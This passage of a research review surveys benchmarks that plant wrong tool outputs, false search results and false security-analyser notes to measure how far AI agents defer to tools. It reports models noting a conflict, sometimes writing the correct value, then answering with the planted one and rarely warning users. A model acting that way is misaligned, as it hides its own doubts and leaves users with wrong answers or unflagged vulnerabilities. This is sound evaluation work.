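Some tests have the opposite gap, because they measure only whether agents use right outputs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750, the agent needs a tool, and the tool's output contradicts something a model might remember, such as an old share price. The other 250 are controls that the agent should answer without a tool.

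Soni scores the 750 tasks by whether the agent calls the expected tool and uses the returned value in its answer. An agent can fail in three ways: making no valid call, calling the tool but not using its value (Result-Ignore), or adding invented details to what the tool returned. A rule-based program and two language models label each response by majority vote.

Nineteen models completed the test with valid records. The best, Grok-4.3, used the tool cleanly on 86.33% of the tasks. Most of its failures were missing calls (11.80% of tasks), and it ignored the tool's value on 1.74%. The Result-Ignore rate was below 6% for every model except the two Llama 3.1 models, whose rates were 11% and 30%. Those two also called tools on 78% and 98% of the controls, while no other model did so on more than 2%.

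In this benchmark the tool is right by definition, so the agent is always correct to follow it. Result-Ignore is close to 1 minus RAIR, measured on items where the designer expects the model's memory to be wrong. The benchmark has no counterpart to RSR, which requires cases where the tool is wrong. As on other benchmarks that assume a correct tool, an agent that copies every output is not penalized.

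Soni's protocol also gives the agent no way to check the tool's value, because it blocks further calls once the value is returned and requires a final answer. An agent that doubts the value can accept it or fall back on memory, and will fail if it chooses memory. A right value that contradicts the agent's memory can look to the agent just like a planted error, so a low Result-Ignore rate may reflect sound judgement about stale memories or a habit of copying. A fairer test would mix tasks where the tool is right with tasks where its value is a planted error, and reward the agent for telling them apart.

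Ignored results were most common in finance, where the median rate across 17 models was 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni tentatively suggests that prices and ratios the models remember compete with the tool's values. Some of the difference may be labelling error, because the rates come from the rule-based program alone, which can misclassify a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result, and the three labellers agreed least in finance.

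### Poor reliance and poor discrimination

Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether each accepted recommendation was right. That rule, which RAIR and RSR also use, conflates two problems. A person may misjudge how often the adviser is right overall, or may know this but be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong. Telling the person the adviser's accuracy might solve the first problem, while the second calls for better information about the item or more reason to study it. The rule also treats cases where the person and the adviser were almost equally likely to be right the same as cases where one was clearly more likely to be.

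They point to a contradiction in published results. When a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet studies that apply the usual rule attribute most of the loss to over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong recommendations. Agent A is in this position, since its accuracy of 65% lies between the model's 60% and the tool's 70%. It appears to follow the tool too seldom when judged by its RAIR, but too often when judged by its displacement rate.

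Their remedy starts from the baseline (the better blanket policy) and the benchmark (a rational choice on each item) described earlier. Between the benchmark and the real decision-maker's score they insert a third quantity, the best score a rational decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the adviser exactly as often as the real one did. Then:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the same reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

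discrimination loss = (best score at the same reliance level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

If the evidence always reveals which source is right, which is a generous assumption, the benchmark in the 200-item example is 85% and the baseline is 70%. Exactly one source was right on 80 items. The tool was right on 50 of those 80, and A also followed it on 50 of the 80. A rational decision-maker who followed the tool equally often would follow it on the 50 items where it was right and score 85%. A therefore has no reliance loss, and its whole shortfall of 20 percentage points is discrimination loss, or 1.33 on Guo and colleagues' scale. B followed the tool on 52 of the 80, two more than the ideal, so it loses one point to reliance and two more to discrimination.

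As long as A cannot tell good outputs from bad, it would still gain five points by copying the tool every time. The method identifies the source of the shortfall, but the easiest way to reduce the shortfall may be to change something else.

The main practical difficulty is estimating the benchmark. If every item is unique, experimental data cannot show which source was more likely to be right on each one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds on it. The upper bound treats the observed outcomes as predictable, so it has the same problem as the oracle gap. For the lower bound, they group similar items, learn which source does better in each group, and test the result on held-out data. If the evidence gives no information about which source is right, the benchmark equals the baseline, and both formulas divide by zero.

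Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had speculated that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews, telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, with similar reliance loss. The AI in that study was so much better than the people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little over copying it.

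The objection applies most strongly to reading RAIR or RSR alone. Together with the number of items behind each, the two ratios show how often an agent followed the tool when exactly one source was right, and how often it chose the right source. They don't show how well it could have chosen from the evidence it had, which requires a benchmark. Guo and colleagues' scores can also weight some errors more heavily than others.

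### When the baseline varies between runs

RSR and the displacement rate assume that the researcher knows which items the model can answer without the tool, but the baseline only estimates this. Under Yang and colleagues' two-out-of-three rule, an item that the model answers correctly 60% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as known. Even if it does, the model would still have a 40% chance of answering it wrong without the tool in any later run.

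Suppose that the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items.

| Rule for counting an item as known | Share of items that pass | Chance that a fresh tool-free run is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right in a single run | 50% | 67% |
| Right in at least two of three runs | 50% | 70% |
| Right in all three runs | 25% | 80% |

Under the two-out-of-three rule, an agent that ignored the tool would have an RSR of 0.70 instead of 1. It would also have an RAIR of 0.30, from items that failed the test but that the model later happened to get right. Its displacement rate would stay near zero, because it would give the tool's wrong answer only by coincidence. The displacement rate is therefore the safer measure of harm when the baseline is noisy. Real models are probably more consistent on most items than this example assumes, so the distortion should usually be smaller. A researcher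 can measure the distortion by rerunning the known items without the tool and using the share the model still gets right as a ceiling for RSR.

A stricter rule makes the baseline more reliable but keeps fewer items, mostly easy ones. Another option is to make the model deterministic, as Soni did by setting the sampling temperature to zero so that models chose the most likely word at each step. This would make baseline answers repeatable, but a model that barely preferred the right answer would look the same as one that strongly preferred it.

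Some items have no usable baseline. For example, a model that has never seen the sales table may decline to name the store with the highest revenue. If the researcher scores the refusal as a wrong answer, the item enters the denominator of RAIR. The agent has no competing answer and can easily accept the tool's output, which inflates RAIR. It makes more sense to group such items separately and report how often the agent accepted right and wrong outputs among them. The adoption rate can include them because it needs no baseline. All of these ratios need a standard of correctness, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language-model outputs are often partly correct or a matter of opinion.

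### Small denominators and paired tests

Each condition in a ratio removes items from its denominator, which makes the estimate less precise. In the 200-item example, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is 74% to 85% for the agreement rate. For A's RSR, which is based on 30 items, it is 19% to 51%. In the hotel-review experiment, each participant saw 16 reviews, so each ratio had roughly four reviews per person.

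Yang and colleagues' results show the same effect. They tested models with a code executor on 300 problems, of which the models answered 85.3% correctly on their own, and the 95% interval for the mean displacement rate was 6.5 points wide. The sub-agent test used 45 documents, baseline accuracy was 28.8%, and the interval was 25.8 points wide.

The denominator also differs between models. In web search, baseline accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 69.5% over 418 questions, so the weakest model's displacement rate covers roughly 160 questions and the strongest model's roughly 290. The larger set probably includes harder questions, on which even the strongest model was less sure. Comparing two models only on questions that both can answer removes this difference but leaves even fewer questions.

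When two agents answer the same items, a paired test uses the data better. McNemar's test looks only at items where one agent succeeds and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each such item is equally likely to favor either one. A and the copier differ on 30 items, with A succeeding on 10 and the copier on 20. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. An unpaired comparison of 65% with 70% gives about 29%. Even with pairing, these 200 items are only weak evidence that A's overrides do harm in general. The evidence for a difference in RSR between A and B is much stronger. The paired test gives a probability below 0.2% no matter how their successes overlap on the 30 items.

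Soni reports p = 0.23 for the difference between the top two models, which is what an unpaired test would give. Because every model answered the same tasks, a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

Yang and colleagues ran their main evaluations three times, but three runs on one item provide less information than one run on each of three items. They therefore calculated their intervals with an item-level bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio each time.

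These problems are worst with accurate tools. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a model is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model's baseline answer will be right and the tool's output wrong on only 3% of items, or six out of 200. A researcher who wanted 100 such items would need to test more than 3,300 or plant errors in the tool's outputs.

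## Experiments that plant wrong answers in search, sub-agents and code execution

To plant a wrong answer, researchers run a tool, change only the part of its correct output that bears on the answer, and give the agent the altered version. They check the log to confirm that the agent received the altered value, then compare the agent's final answer with the right value and the planted one. They can also give the agent the same item with the output unaltered. Only the planted error differs between the two conditions, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from it.

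Planting wrong answers lets researchers control which errors an agent meets, but it loses some realism. Researchers choose how often the tool errs and what its errors look like, and both choices affect the result. *RITE* took its error types from research on faulty databases and on factual mistakes in summaries.

### Earlier experiments

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models 1,294 questions, each with a retrieved passage, and altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts, for example by multiplying a drug dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the model was right on its own and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the passage was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus was much better at telling the two cases apart. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave five models a calculator that changed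 a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it.

Later experiments added other faults and longer tasks. Kraishan describes PALADIN, which trained agents to recover from execution errors; ReliabilityBench, which injected timeouts and changed data formats; and ToolMaze, where recovery suffered most when a fault gave no explicit signal. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupted the tool feedback given to agents solving mathematics problems. Haiku's score fell from 28 correct answers out of 28 to 21 out of 29, and the more capable Sonnet's fell from 31 out of 31 to 22 out of 27. These samples are small, and Kraishan warns that results from different fault-planting studies aren't directly comparable, because their tasks, faults and definitions of success differ.

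### Three tools and their planted errors

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a much larger test, with three tools and 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families.

In the search test, agents answered factual questions using a search service that returned up to five results per query. Each question had three wrong answers, fixed in advance:

- A plausible answer had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, it was Olaf Scholz.
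- An unrelated answer was the right answer to some other question, such as "11".
- An invented answer was a fictitious name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an absurd number or date.

Another language model rewrote the search results so that the wrong answer fitted in naturally, and removed the right answer, even from the web addresses. If no result addressed the question, it added the wrong answer to the most relevant one. The agent could search again with different words, but the model edited those results in the same way.

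In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise three named documents and could have a second model read each one. Each request to the second model returned a stored five-sentence summary. One version of the summary replaced a main claim with a false one, such as the claim that the Transformer (the network design behind most language models) uses convolution instead of attention. The other kept every true claim and added a false one.

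In the code test, agents wrote short programs to solve arithmetic problems. The test software then changed every number that a program printed:

planted value = s × o × r or s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p / 100

Here o is the correct output, s is +1 or −1, and p sets the size of the error. For small errors, p ranged from 1 to 100, so r was between 1.01 and 2. For large errors, p ranged from 101 to 10,000, so r was between 2.01 and 101. The researchers drew p on a logarithmic scale, so the median small error was about 10%. Half the errors also reversed the sign.

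One problem is to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. When p is 20, the factor r is 1.2, so the tool returns 8.456 if it multiplies the correct answer by r and 5.872 if it divides by r. With the sign reversed, it returns −8.456 or −5.872. Each problem kept the same factor, so running the code again gave the same wrong number.

A program graded the arithmetic answers. For search and summaries, the language model Qwen3.5-27B judged whether the final answer contained the planted content. On 200 search answers labelled by three people, it agreed with the majority about adoption in 98.5% of cases. It missed three of 31 adoptions and reported no false ones, so the search results may slightly understate adoption. For summaries, Yang and colleagues left out 29 of 155 that human labellers had given three different labels. The judge matched the majority on 94.4% of the remaining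 126, which were the clearer cases.

### Adoption across tools and models

The table gives results for plausible wrong answers planted in search results, replaced claims in summaries and small errors in code. Displacement means that the model adopts the wrong tool output on an item it could answer without the tool.

| Tool | Mean adoption | Range across models | Mean displacement | Range across models |
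|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% | 21.3% to 76.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% | 14.1% to 49.0% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% | 4.7% to 60.2% |

The denominator for the code figures includes every scheduled run, even those that produced no usable answer, while the denominator for the search figures includes only runs in which the planted answer reached the agent. Adoption among code runs in which the agent saw a wrong number may therefore be somewhat higher than 35.5%.

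No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the small errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible errors from search. Skill at the task did not give much protection either. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems on its own, yet gave the planted number on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Reasoning at length before answering helped somewhat. The larger Qwen model adopted 37.9% of small code errors in its ordinary version and 19.2% in its reasoning version.

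Agents did screen out some implausible answers. In search, they adopted 12.6% of the unrelated answers and 36.9% of the invented ones. An invented name is at least the right kind of answer to a question about a chancellor, while "11" is not. This suggests that agents checked whether an answer was the right kind more than whether the person existed. Wu and colleagues had already found that models adopted a passage's answer less often the more it differed from their own.

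In arithmetic, whether an error reversed the sign seems to have mattered more than its size. Agents adopted 24.5% of large errors and 35.5% of small ones. Among the small errors, they adopted 56.3% of those that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. A real fault that causes small errors without reversing the sign could therefore mislead these agents more than half the time. In *Tools Fail*, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 also spotted reversed signs most easily.

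Adoption was also higher where the models had less to go on:

- Agents adopted 13.0% of small errors in addition and 57.1% in logarithms. GPT-5.4-mini gave the planted number for 98.7% of the logarithms, although about half of those numbers had the wrong sign.
- They adopted 24.0% of false claims about papers published before the models' training ended, and 55.4% about papers published afterwards.
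- In search, they adopted 59.7% of plausible errors on facts that never change, 66.1% on facts that change slowly and 76.6% on facts that change fast.

Yang and colleagues tested whether more capable models do better by giving 90 of the search questions to four models they class as frontier: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption was between 48.9% and 59.3%. Displacement was between 33.3% and 40.0%, lower than the main test's average of 56.4%, though two of the 14 models in that test, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had lower displacement still. These estimates are rough because each model answered each question only once without the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 also received the planted answer on only 60% of the questions, so the interval around its 33.3% displacement runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

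### Harder tasks and pairs of tools

Three further tests used tasks closer to practical work, each with some of the models. On 60 questions that required two to four steps of searching, adoption averaged 58.9% and displacement 47.3%. On 871 arithmetic word problems, the averages were 21.5% and 21.4%. The word problems used small errors that never reversed the sign, so the fairest comparison is with the 56.3% for bare arithmetic. Agents resisted these errors much better in word problems than in bare arithmetic, although the two tests used different sets of models.

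Agents accepted wrong outputs most often in a test of 60 four-choice questions about long documents. They never saw the documents and could only ask a sub-agent for a report. When the report supported a wrong option, the agents chose that option 94.7% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the report. They had little reason to choose differently. Without the report they were right on 40.3% of questions, when guessing would give 25%, so some of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. With a correct report they were right 99.2% of the time.

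In another test, Yang and colleagues made six models combine two tools. In each of the 54 tasks, the model had to find a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and then do a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools gave correct outputs. When both gave wrong outputs, accuracy fell to 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if search did. In the search version, agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations that followed. If those errors were independent, an agent would avoid both 18% of the time, which is close to the observed 19.8%.

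### The same wrong answer from a tool and from a user

Agents might adopt these errors simply because the errors are in the text they read. To test this, the researchers gave six models the same kinds of wrong content in three ways: as a tool's output, as something the user had found, and under a heading that labelled it as context.

For search and summaries, the source of the wrong answer made little difference. Mean adoption in search was 75.4% when the answer came from the tool, 77.4% when it came from the user and 82.7% when it appeared under the context heading. For summaries, the figures were 39.0%, 36.7% and 37.4%, in the same order. The source made a large difference for code, where the models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers from the code executor, 1.8% of those from the user and 3.8% of those under the heading.

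Models may trust a code executor more than a person who states a number, but the experiment cannot isolate this effect. Yang and colleagues point out that the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the interaction. In the tool condition, the prompt told the agent to use the executor, and the agent wrote the program whose output it then read, whereas in the user condition it only received a number. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

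A correct number from the user seems to have helped the models. With one, their accuracy was near 97%, about 3 points lower than with a correct tool output, while the same six models averaged about 86% with no number at all. Wrong numbers from the user hardly ever misled them. The models may have used the user's number to check their own work, or any number in the prompt may have made them calculate more carefully. Either way, they could usually tell that these numbers were wrong when they weren't working through the executor.

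### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Agents often showed signs of doubt before adopting an error. They tended to make more tool calls when outputs were wrong, especially with the code executor. Yang and colleagues examined six models' reasoning before their final answers in runs where the agent adopted a small or plausible error.

The clearest evidence comes from the two Qwen models that expose their full reasoning. In code-test runs where the smaller model adopted the wrong answer, it mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time. The larger model mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of such runs and the correct value in 64.2%. Both models had therefore often written down the right number before answering with the wrong one. This happened less often in search, where the two models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs where they adopted the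 wrong answer, and the correct value in 17.6% and 28.5%.

Users seldom learned of these doubts. Across all grades of error in search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a planted error contained a warning about it. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included one in 53.3% of the search answers where it adopted an error. Excluding that model, the overall rate was 1.5%.

The traces have several limits as evidence:

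- They come only from runs that ended in adoption. They don't show how often a model that mentioned a conflict went on to reject the output, or how often models raise similar doubts about correct outputs.
- A conflict could be a remark about rounding or formatting. The automated labels also found somewhat more conflicts than human labellers did.
- A mention of the correct value counted whether or not the model endorsed it. The model may have listed it as one of several candidates.
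- GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so silence there does not mean that the model noticed nothing. The code figures for the two Gemini models rest on three and five summaries.

Even a full trace is text that the model wrote, and it may leave out whatever actually determined the answer.

The researchers therefore also examined three models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They used the activations just after the code executor's first output to classify that output as correct or corrupted, and included only runs in which the agent went on to accept it. The probes scored 0.997, 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

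The activations therefore differ almost every time, but the difference need not reflect a judgement that the output is wrong. Many corrupted numbers had the wrong sign or were many times too large, and multiplying by an arbitrary factor may also leave an unusual string of digits. A probe could use any of these surface features. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it chooses its answer.

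Older models showed a related gap between spotting an error and answering correctly. In *Tools Fail*, GPT-3.5 answered only 23% of problems correctly when the calculator was broken and the prompt asked for a direct answer but gave no warning. When asked only to accept or reject each output, it was right 79% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of those outputs were correct, but the model still detected many errors it would otherwise have copied.

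### Prompts and reliability labels

If agents can often detect errors, the right instruction might make them act on them. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt. In Compare, they told the agent to weigh the tool's output against what it already knew. In Verify, they told it to make one substantially different check if the output conflicted with its knowledge or with the task. In Disclose, they told it to report any conflicting evidence and explain its choice.

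Each cell gives accuracy with correct outputs, followed by adoption of planted errors, averaged over six models.

| Tool | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

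Verify gave the best balance, because it lowered adoption with every tool with almost no loss of accuracy. The table overstates the improvement in search, because the prompts also changed which questions exposed the agent to the planted answer. On questions where the agent saw the planted answer both with and without the instruction, Verify lowered adoption by 4.0 points and Compare by 5.3.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the Compare instruction lowered accuracy because it encouraged agents to question reliable outputs. In search, though, nearly all of the loss came from the smaller ordinary Qwen model, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The average of the other five models hardly changed. With planted errors, the same instruction reduced the share of runs in which the smaller Qwen model saw the planted answer from about 90% to 49%. The model may have searched less often, or used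 poorer queries, instead of reading the results more critically.

Verify was also unlikely to succeed through a second tool call, because a second search returned altered results and a second program returned a number changed by the same factor. Any benefit had to come mainly from the model's own knowledge or calculation, so Verify might work better where another source has the right answer.

In *Tools Fail*, warning GPT-3.5 that the calculator might be wrong raised its accuracy with a broken calculator from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. But in the accept-or-reject task, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs as well.

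Labels on the search results had a weaker effect. With an instruction to consider the label, mean adoption was 70.3% when results carried a "low reliability" label and 74.9% when they carried a "high reliability" one. Without the instruction, labels made no clear difference. Adoption stayed between 71.1% and 72.4% whether the named source was Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. Only altered results carried labels, so the test does not show how much a "low reliability" label would reduce accuracy when the result is correct.

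An outside program can also choose between the answers a model gives with and without the passage. Wu and colleagues put the model's probabilities for the two answers on a common scale and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where either the model or the passage was right. But it also made the model about four times as likely to keep its own wrong answer when the passage was right.

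### Training and changes to internal activations

Four training methods had mixed results on the search task. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example runs, in this case successful runs with correct tool outputs. The second added runs in which the model had resisted a wrong output. The third, preference training (DPO), trained the model to prefer a response that resisted an error over one that adopted it. The fourth, reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarded correct answers whether the search results were right or wrong.

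Each cell gives the change in accuracy with correct outputs, followed by the change in adoption, in percentage points.

| Training method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, correct outputs only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation, resistance added | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
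| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and for two of them the change was too small to distinguish from no change. The imitation examples came from Qwen, which may be why they harmed the other models more. The training sets were small, with 258 example runs in the larger imitation set and 327 preference pairs, so the results give little indication of what training on a larger scale could do.

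A fifth method, distillation, trained Gemma-4-12B on signals from a teacher model and made both measures worse. Accuracy when tool outputs were correct fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%.

Steering changes a model's activations while it is answering, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations after corrupted and correct outputs, then added some of that difference as the model worked on 100 new arithmetic problems. With a small amount added, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate fell from 58% to 45%, its accuracy with wrong outputs rose from 23% to 29%, and its accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100%. At the strongest setting, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs fell to 10%.

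Steering helped the other models less. The strongest setting lowered GPT-OSS-20B's adoption from 46% to 31%, but it left more runs without a usable answer and reduced accuracy with correct outputs from 100% to 87%. For Gemma-4-31B, weak steering lowered adoption from 28% to 25%. Accuracy was 99% with correct outputs but fell from 17% to 7% with wrong ones. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction raised accuracy with wrong outputs to as much as 36%, though the researchers did not test this with correct outputs. Gemma's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction simply represents a belief that the output is wrong.

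### When adopting a planted answer is reasonable

If a model recalls one office-holder but five search results name another, it has good reason to accept the results. A planted error about a fact that changes over time is hard for the model to distinguish from a real update.

However, changing facts cannot explain most of the cases where models dropped a right answer for a wrong one. On questions the models could answer alone, plausible errors displaced the right answer 53.9% of the time when the fact never changes and 56.1% of the time when it changes fast. If agents were allowing for outdated knowledge, they should have kept the right answer much more often when the fact never changes. Several models even dropped the correct answer that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth.

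*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats the choice between a model's memory and a retrieved text as a Bayesian decision. It depends on how often such texts are right in the setting where the system works, and on any evidence that distinguishes the two sources in the case at hand. Suppose search is right 95% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds favour search by:

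(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 8 to 1

The agent should then accept the search result. If the model is 99% sure of a fact, such as the one about Laika, the same calculation gives odds of about 5 to 1 against the search result, and the agent should keep its own answer. An agent that followed this rule would adopt many planted errors, but mainly on questions where it knew little.

A test in which every output is wrong penalises an agent that expects its tools to work. Wu and colleagues warn that their data contain more errors than real retrieval would, so their rates do not estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary use. Tools' real error rates are hard to establish. The fault detector in *Outcome Monitors* flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, but it caught fewer than half of the faults the researchers planted based on real incidents.

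This argument is strongest for the code executor. A real Python interpreter almost never multiplies two numbers incorrectly, so an agent that trusts it over its own arithmetic is following a sound policy. The argument is weaker when the output has an impossible sign or the agent has worked out the right value another way. Even in those cases, the agent could report the disagreement to the user without deciding which number is right.

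Whether a model should follow a document that conflicts with its own knowledge also depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes work in which the model had to follow the document if the task was based only on the document, but resist the same conflicting information if the task was based only on the model's knowledge. The agents that summarised documents were somewhere in between. The user wanted to know what each document said, and the sub-agent's report was the only account the agent could obtain.

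In the search test, every result that dealt with the question also supported the planted answer, even after further searches, so an agent that compared sources would have found them agreeing on the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues trained some models on sets of one wrong result and four right ones, but they report no evaluation on such a mixture. Wu and colleagues ran a closer test by adding four related documents to each altered passage. With these documents, GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with the planted one 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% without them. Claude Opus's rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, but when its own answer was wrong, it also followed a correct passage less often, 77.8% of the time instead of 90.1%.

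## How deference varies with what is claimed and who claims it

Suppose a model accepts 80% of its tool's false claims that code is safe, but only 20% of the tool's false claims that code is dangerous. If both kinds of claim are equally common, its adoption rate is 50%, the same as for a model that accepts half of each, but it will miss more real flaws. The planted errors described so far were mostly wrong names, numbers and facts, which don't make code seem safer or more dangerous. In October 2026, Liu and Gao gave planted false claims of both kinds to models that audit code for security flaws.

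### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, for C and C++, where a missing check can let a program read or write memory it should not touch. For each risky operation in a function, such as looking up an array element, the analyser's notes list the checks that protect the operation and what the function doesn't guarantee. A model read the function and the notes, then had to call the function vulnerable or safe.

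The functions came from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs the vulnerable version of a function with the version that fixed it. The main set had 187 pairs. The researchers audited them under six conditions, though some conditions applied to only part of the set:

- no notes;
- all the analyser's notes, which were true;
- only the true notes about operations that the fix touched;
- only true notes about other operations;
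- a false assurance, which told the model that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked;
- a false alarm, which told the model that a check in a patched function was missing or gave no protection.

A careful reader of the function could refute every false note. One false assurance claimed that line 12 checked an index, but line 12 was only a return statement. Across four sets, the study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

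Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points for each of the two models tested this way, too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. Each cell below gives the share of correct verdicts with true notes, then with false ones.

| Model | Vulnerable functions, false assurance | Patched functions, false alarm |
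|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The comparisons cover 83 vulnerable and 67 patched functions, except for deepseek-v4-pro, which audited only 29 and 28. With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with true notes (p = 0.012). With false alarms, it correctly cleared eight more patched functions than with true notes, and flagged none that it had previously cleared. The alarm apparently led the model to examine the operation, where it found the check that was missing according to the note. Over all 150 functions, deepseek-chat gave only one fewer correct verdict with false notes than with true ones, so overall accuracy would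 have made the false notes look harmless.

Part of the 11-point fall may come from losing a useful warning, rather than from the false assurance that replaced it. The true notes on a vulnerable function usually warn that a check is missing. Such notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over no notes, though this gain was not significant.

### Why accuracy misleads when a model flags almost everything

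With true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of functions vulnerable, so it found most of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 31% of the patched ones. A model that called every function vulnerable would score 100% on vulnerable functions and 0% on patched ones whatever the notes claimed, so it could appear to judge the code independently. Liu and Gao found that their models differed mainly in how readily they flagged code and much less in how well they distinguished vulnerable functions from patched ones.

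They therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

A shift of 1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, and 0 means they had the same effect as true notes. A negative shift means they moved verdicts away from their claim. The asymmetry is positive if false assurances shift verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do.

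Assume first that every answer from deepseek-chat contained a verdict. The share of vulnerable functions it called safe rose from 25% to 36%, so the assurance shift is 0.11. The share of patched functions it called vulnerable fell from 33% to 21%, so the alarm shift is −0.12. The asymmetry is then:

0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23

Deepseek-chat gave no verdict on two of the ten vulnerable functions it lost. They count as errors in the accuracy figures but not as "safe" verdicts, which lowers the asymmetry to about 0.20.

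The calculation also shows that the measure cannot remove the effect of a model's leaning towards one verdict, as Liu and Gao acknowledge. When every answer contains a verdict, each shift is the change in accuracy with its sign reversed, which puts the two changes on a common scale but does not correct for the leaning. With true notes, qwen-plus flagged 88% of vulnerable functions and 69% of patched ones. A false assurance could therefore change the verdict on 88% of vulnerable functions, while a false alarm could change it on only 31% of patched ones. If each changed one in ten of the verdicts available to it, the asymmetry would be about 0.06 even though the model was equally susceptible to both. Having fewer verdicts to change cannot make the alarm shift negative, however, so the backfiring must have another explanation.

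A positive asymmetry doesn't prove that false assurances misled a model either. The asymmetry for deepseek-flash is about 0.14, but all of it comes from false alarms that backfired. False assurances slightly raised its detection of vulnerable functions, if they changed it at all. Reports should therefore give both shifts as well as their difference.

### The replication on seven new models

Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from the four models in the table, whose mean asymmetry was +0.13. To test it, they wrote down a hypothesis and an analysis plan, then ran seven models they had not used before. The mean asymmetry across these seven was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06.

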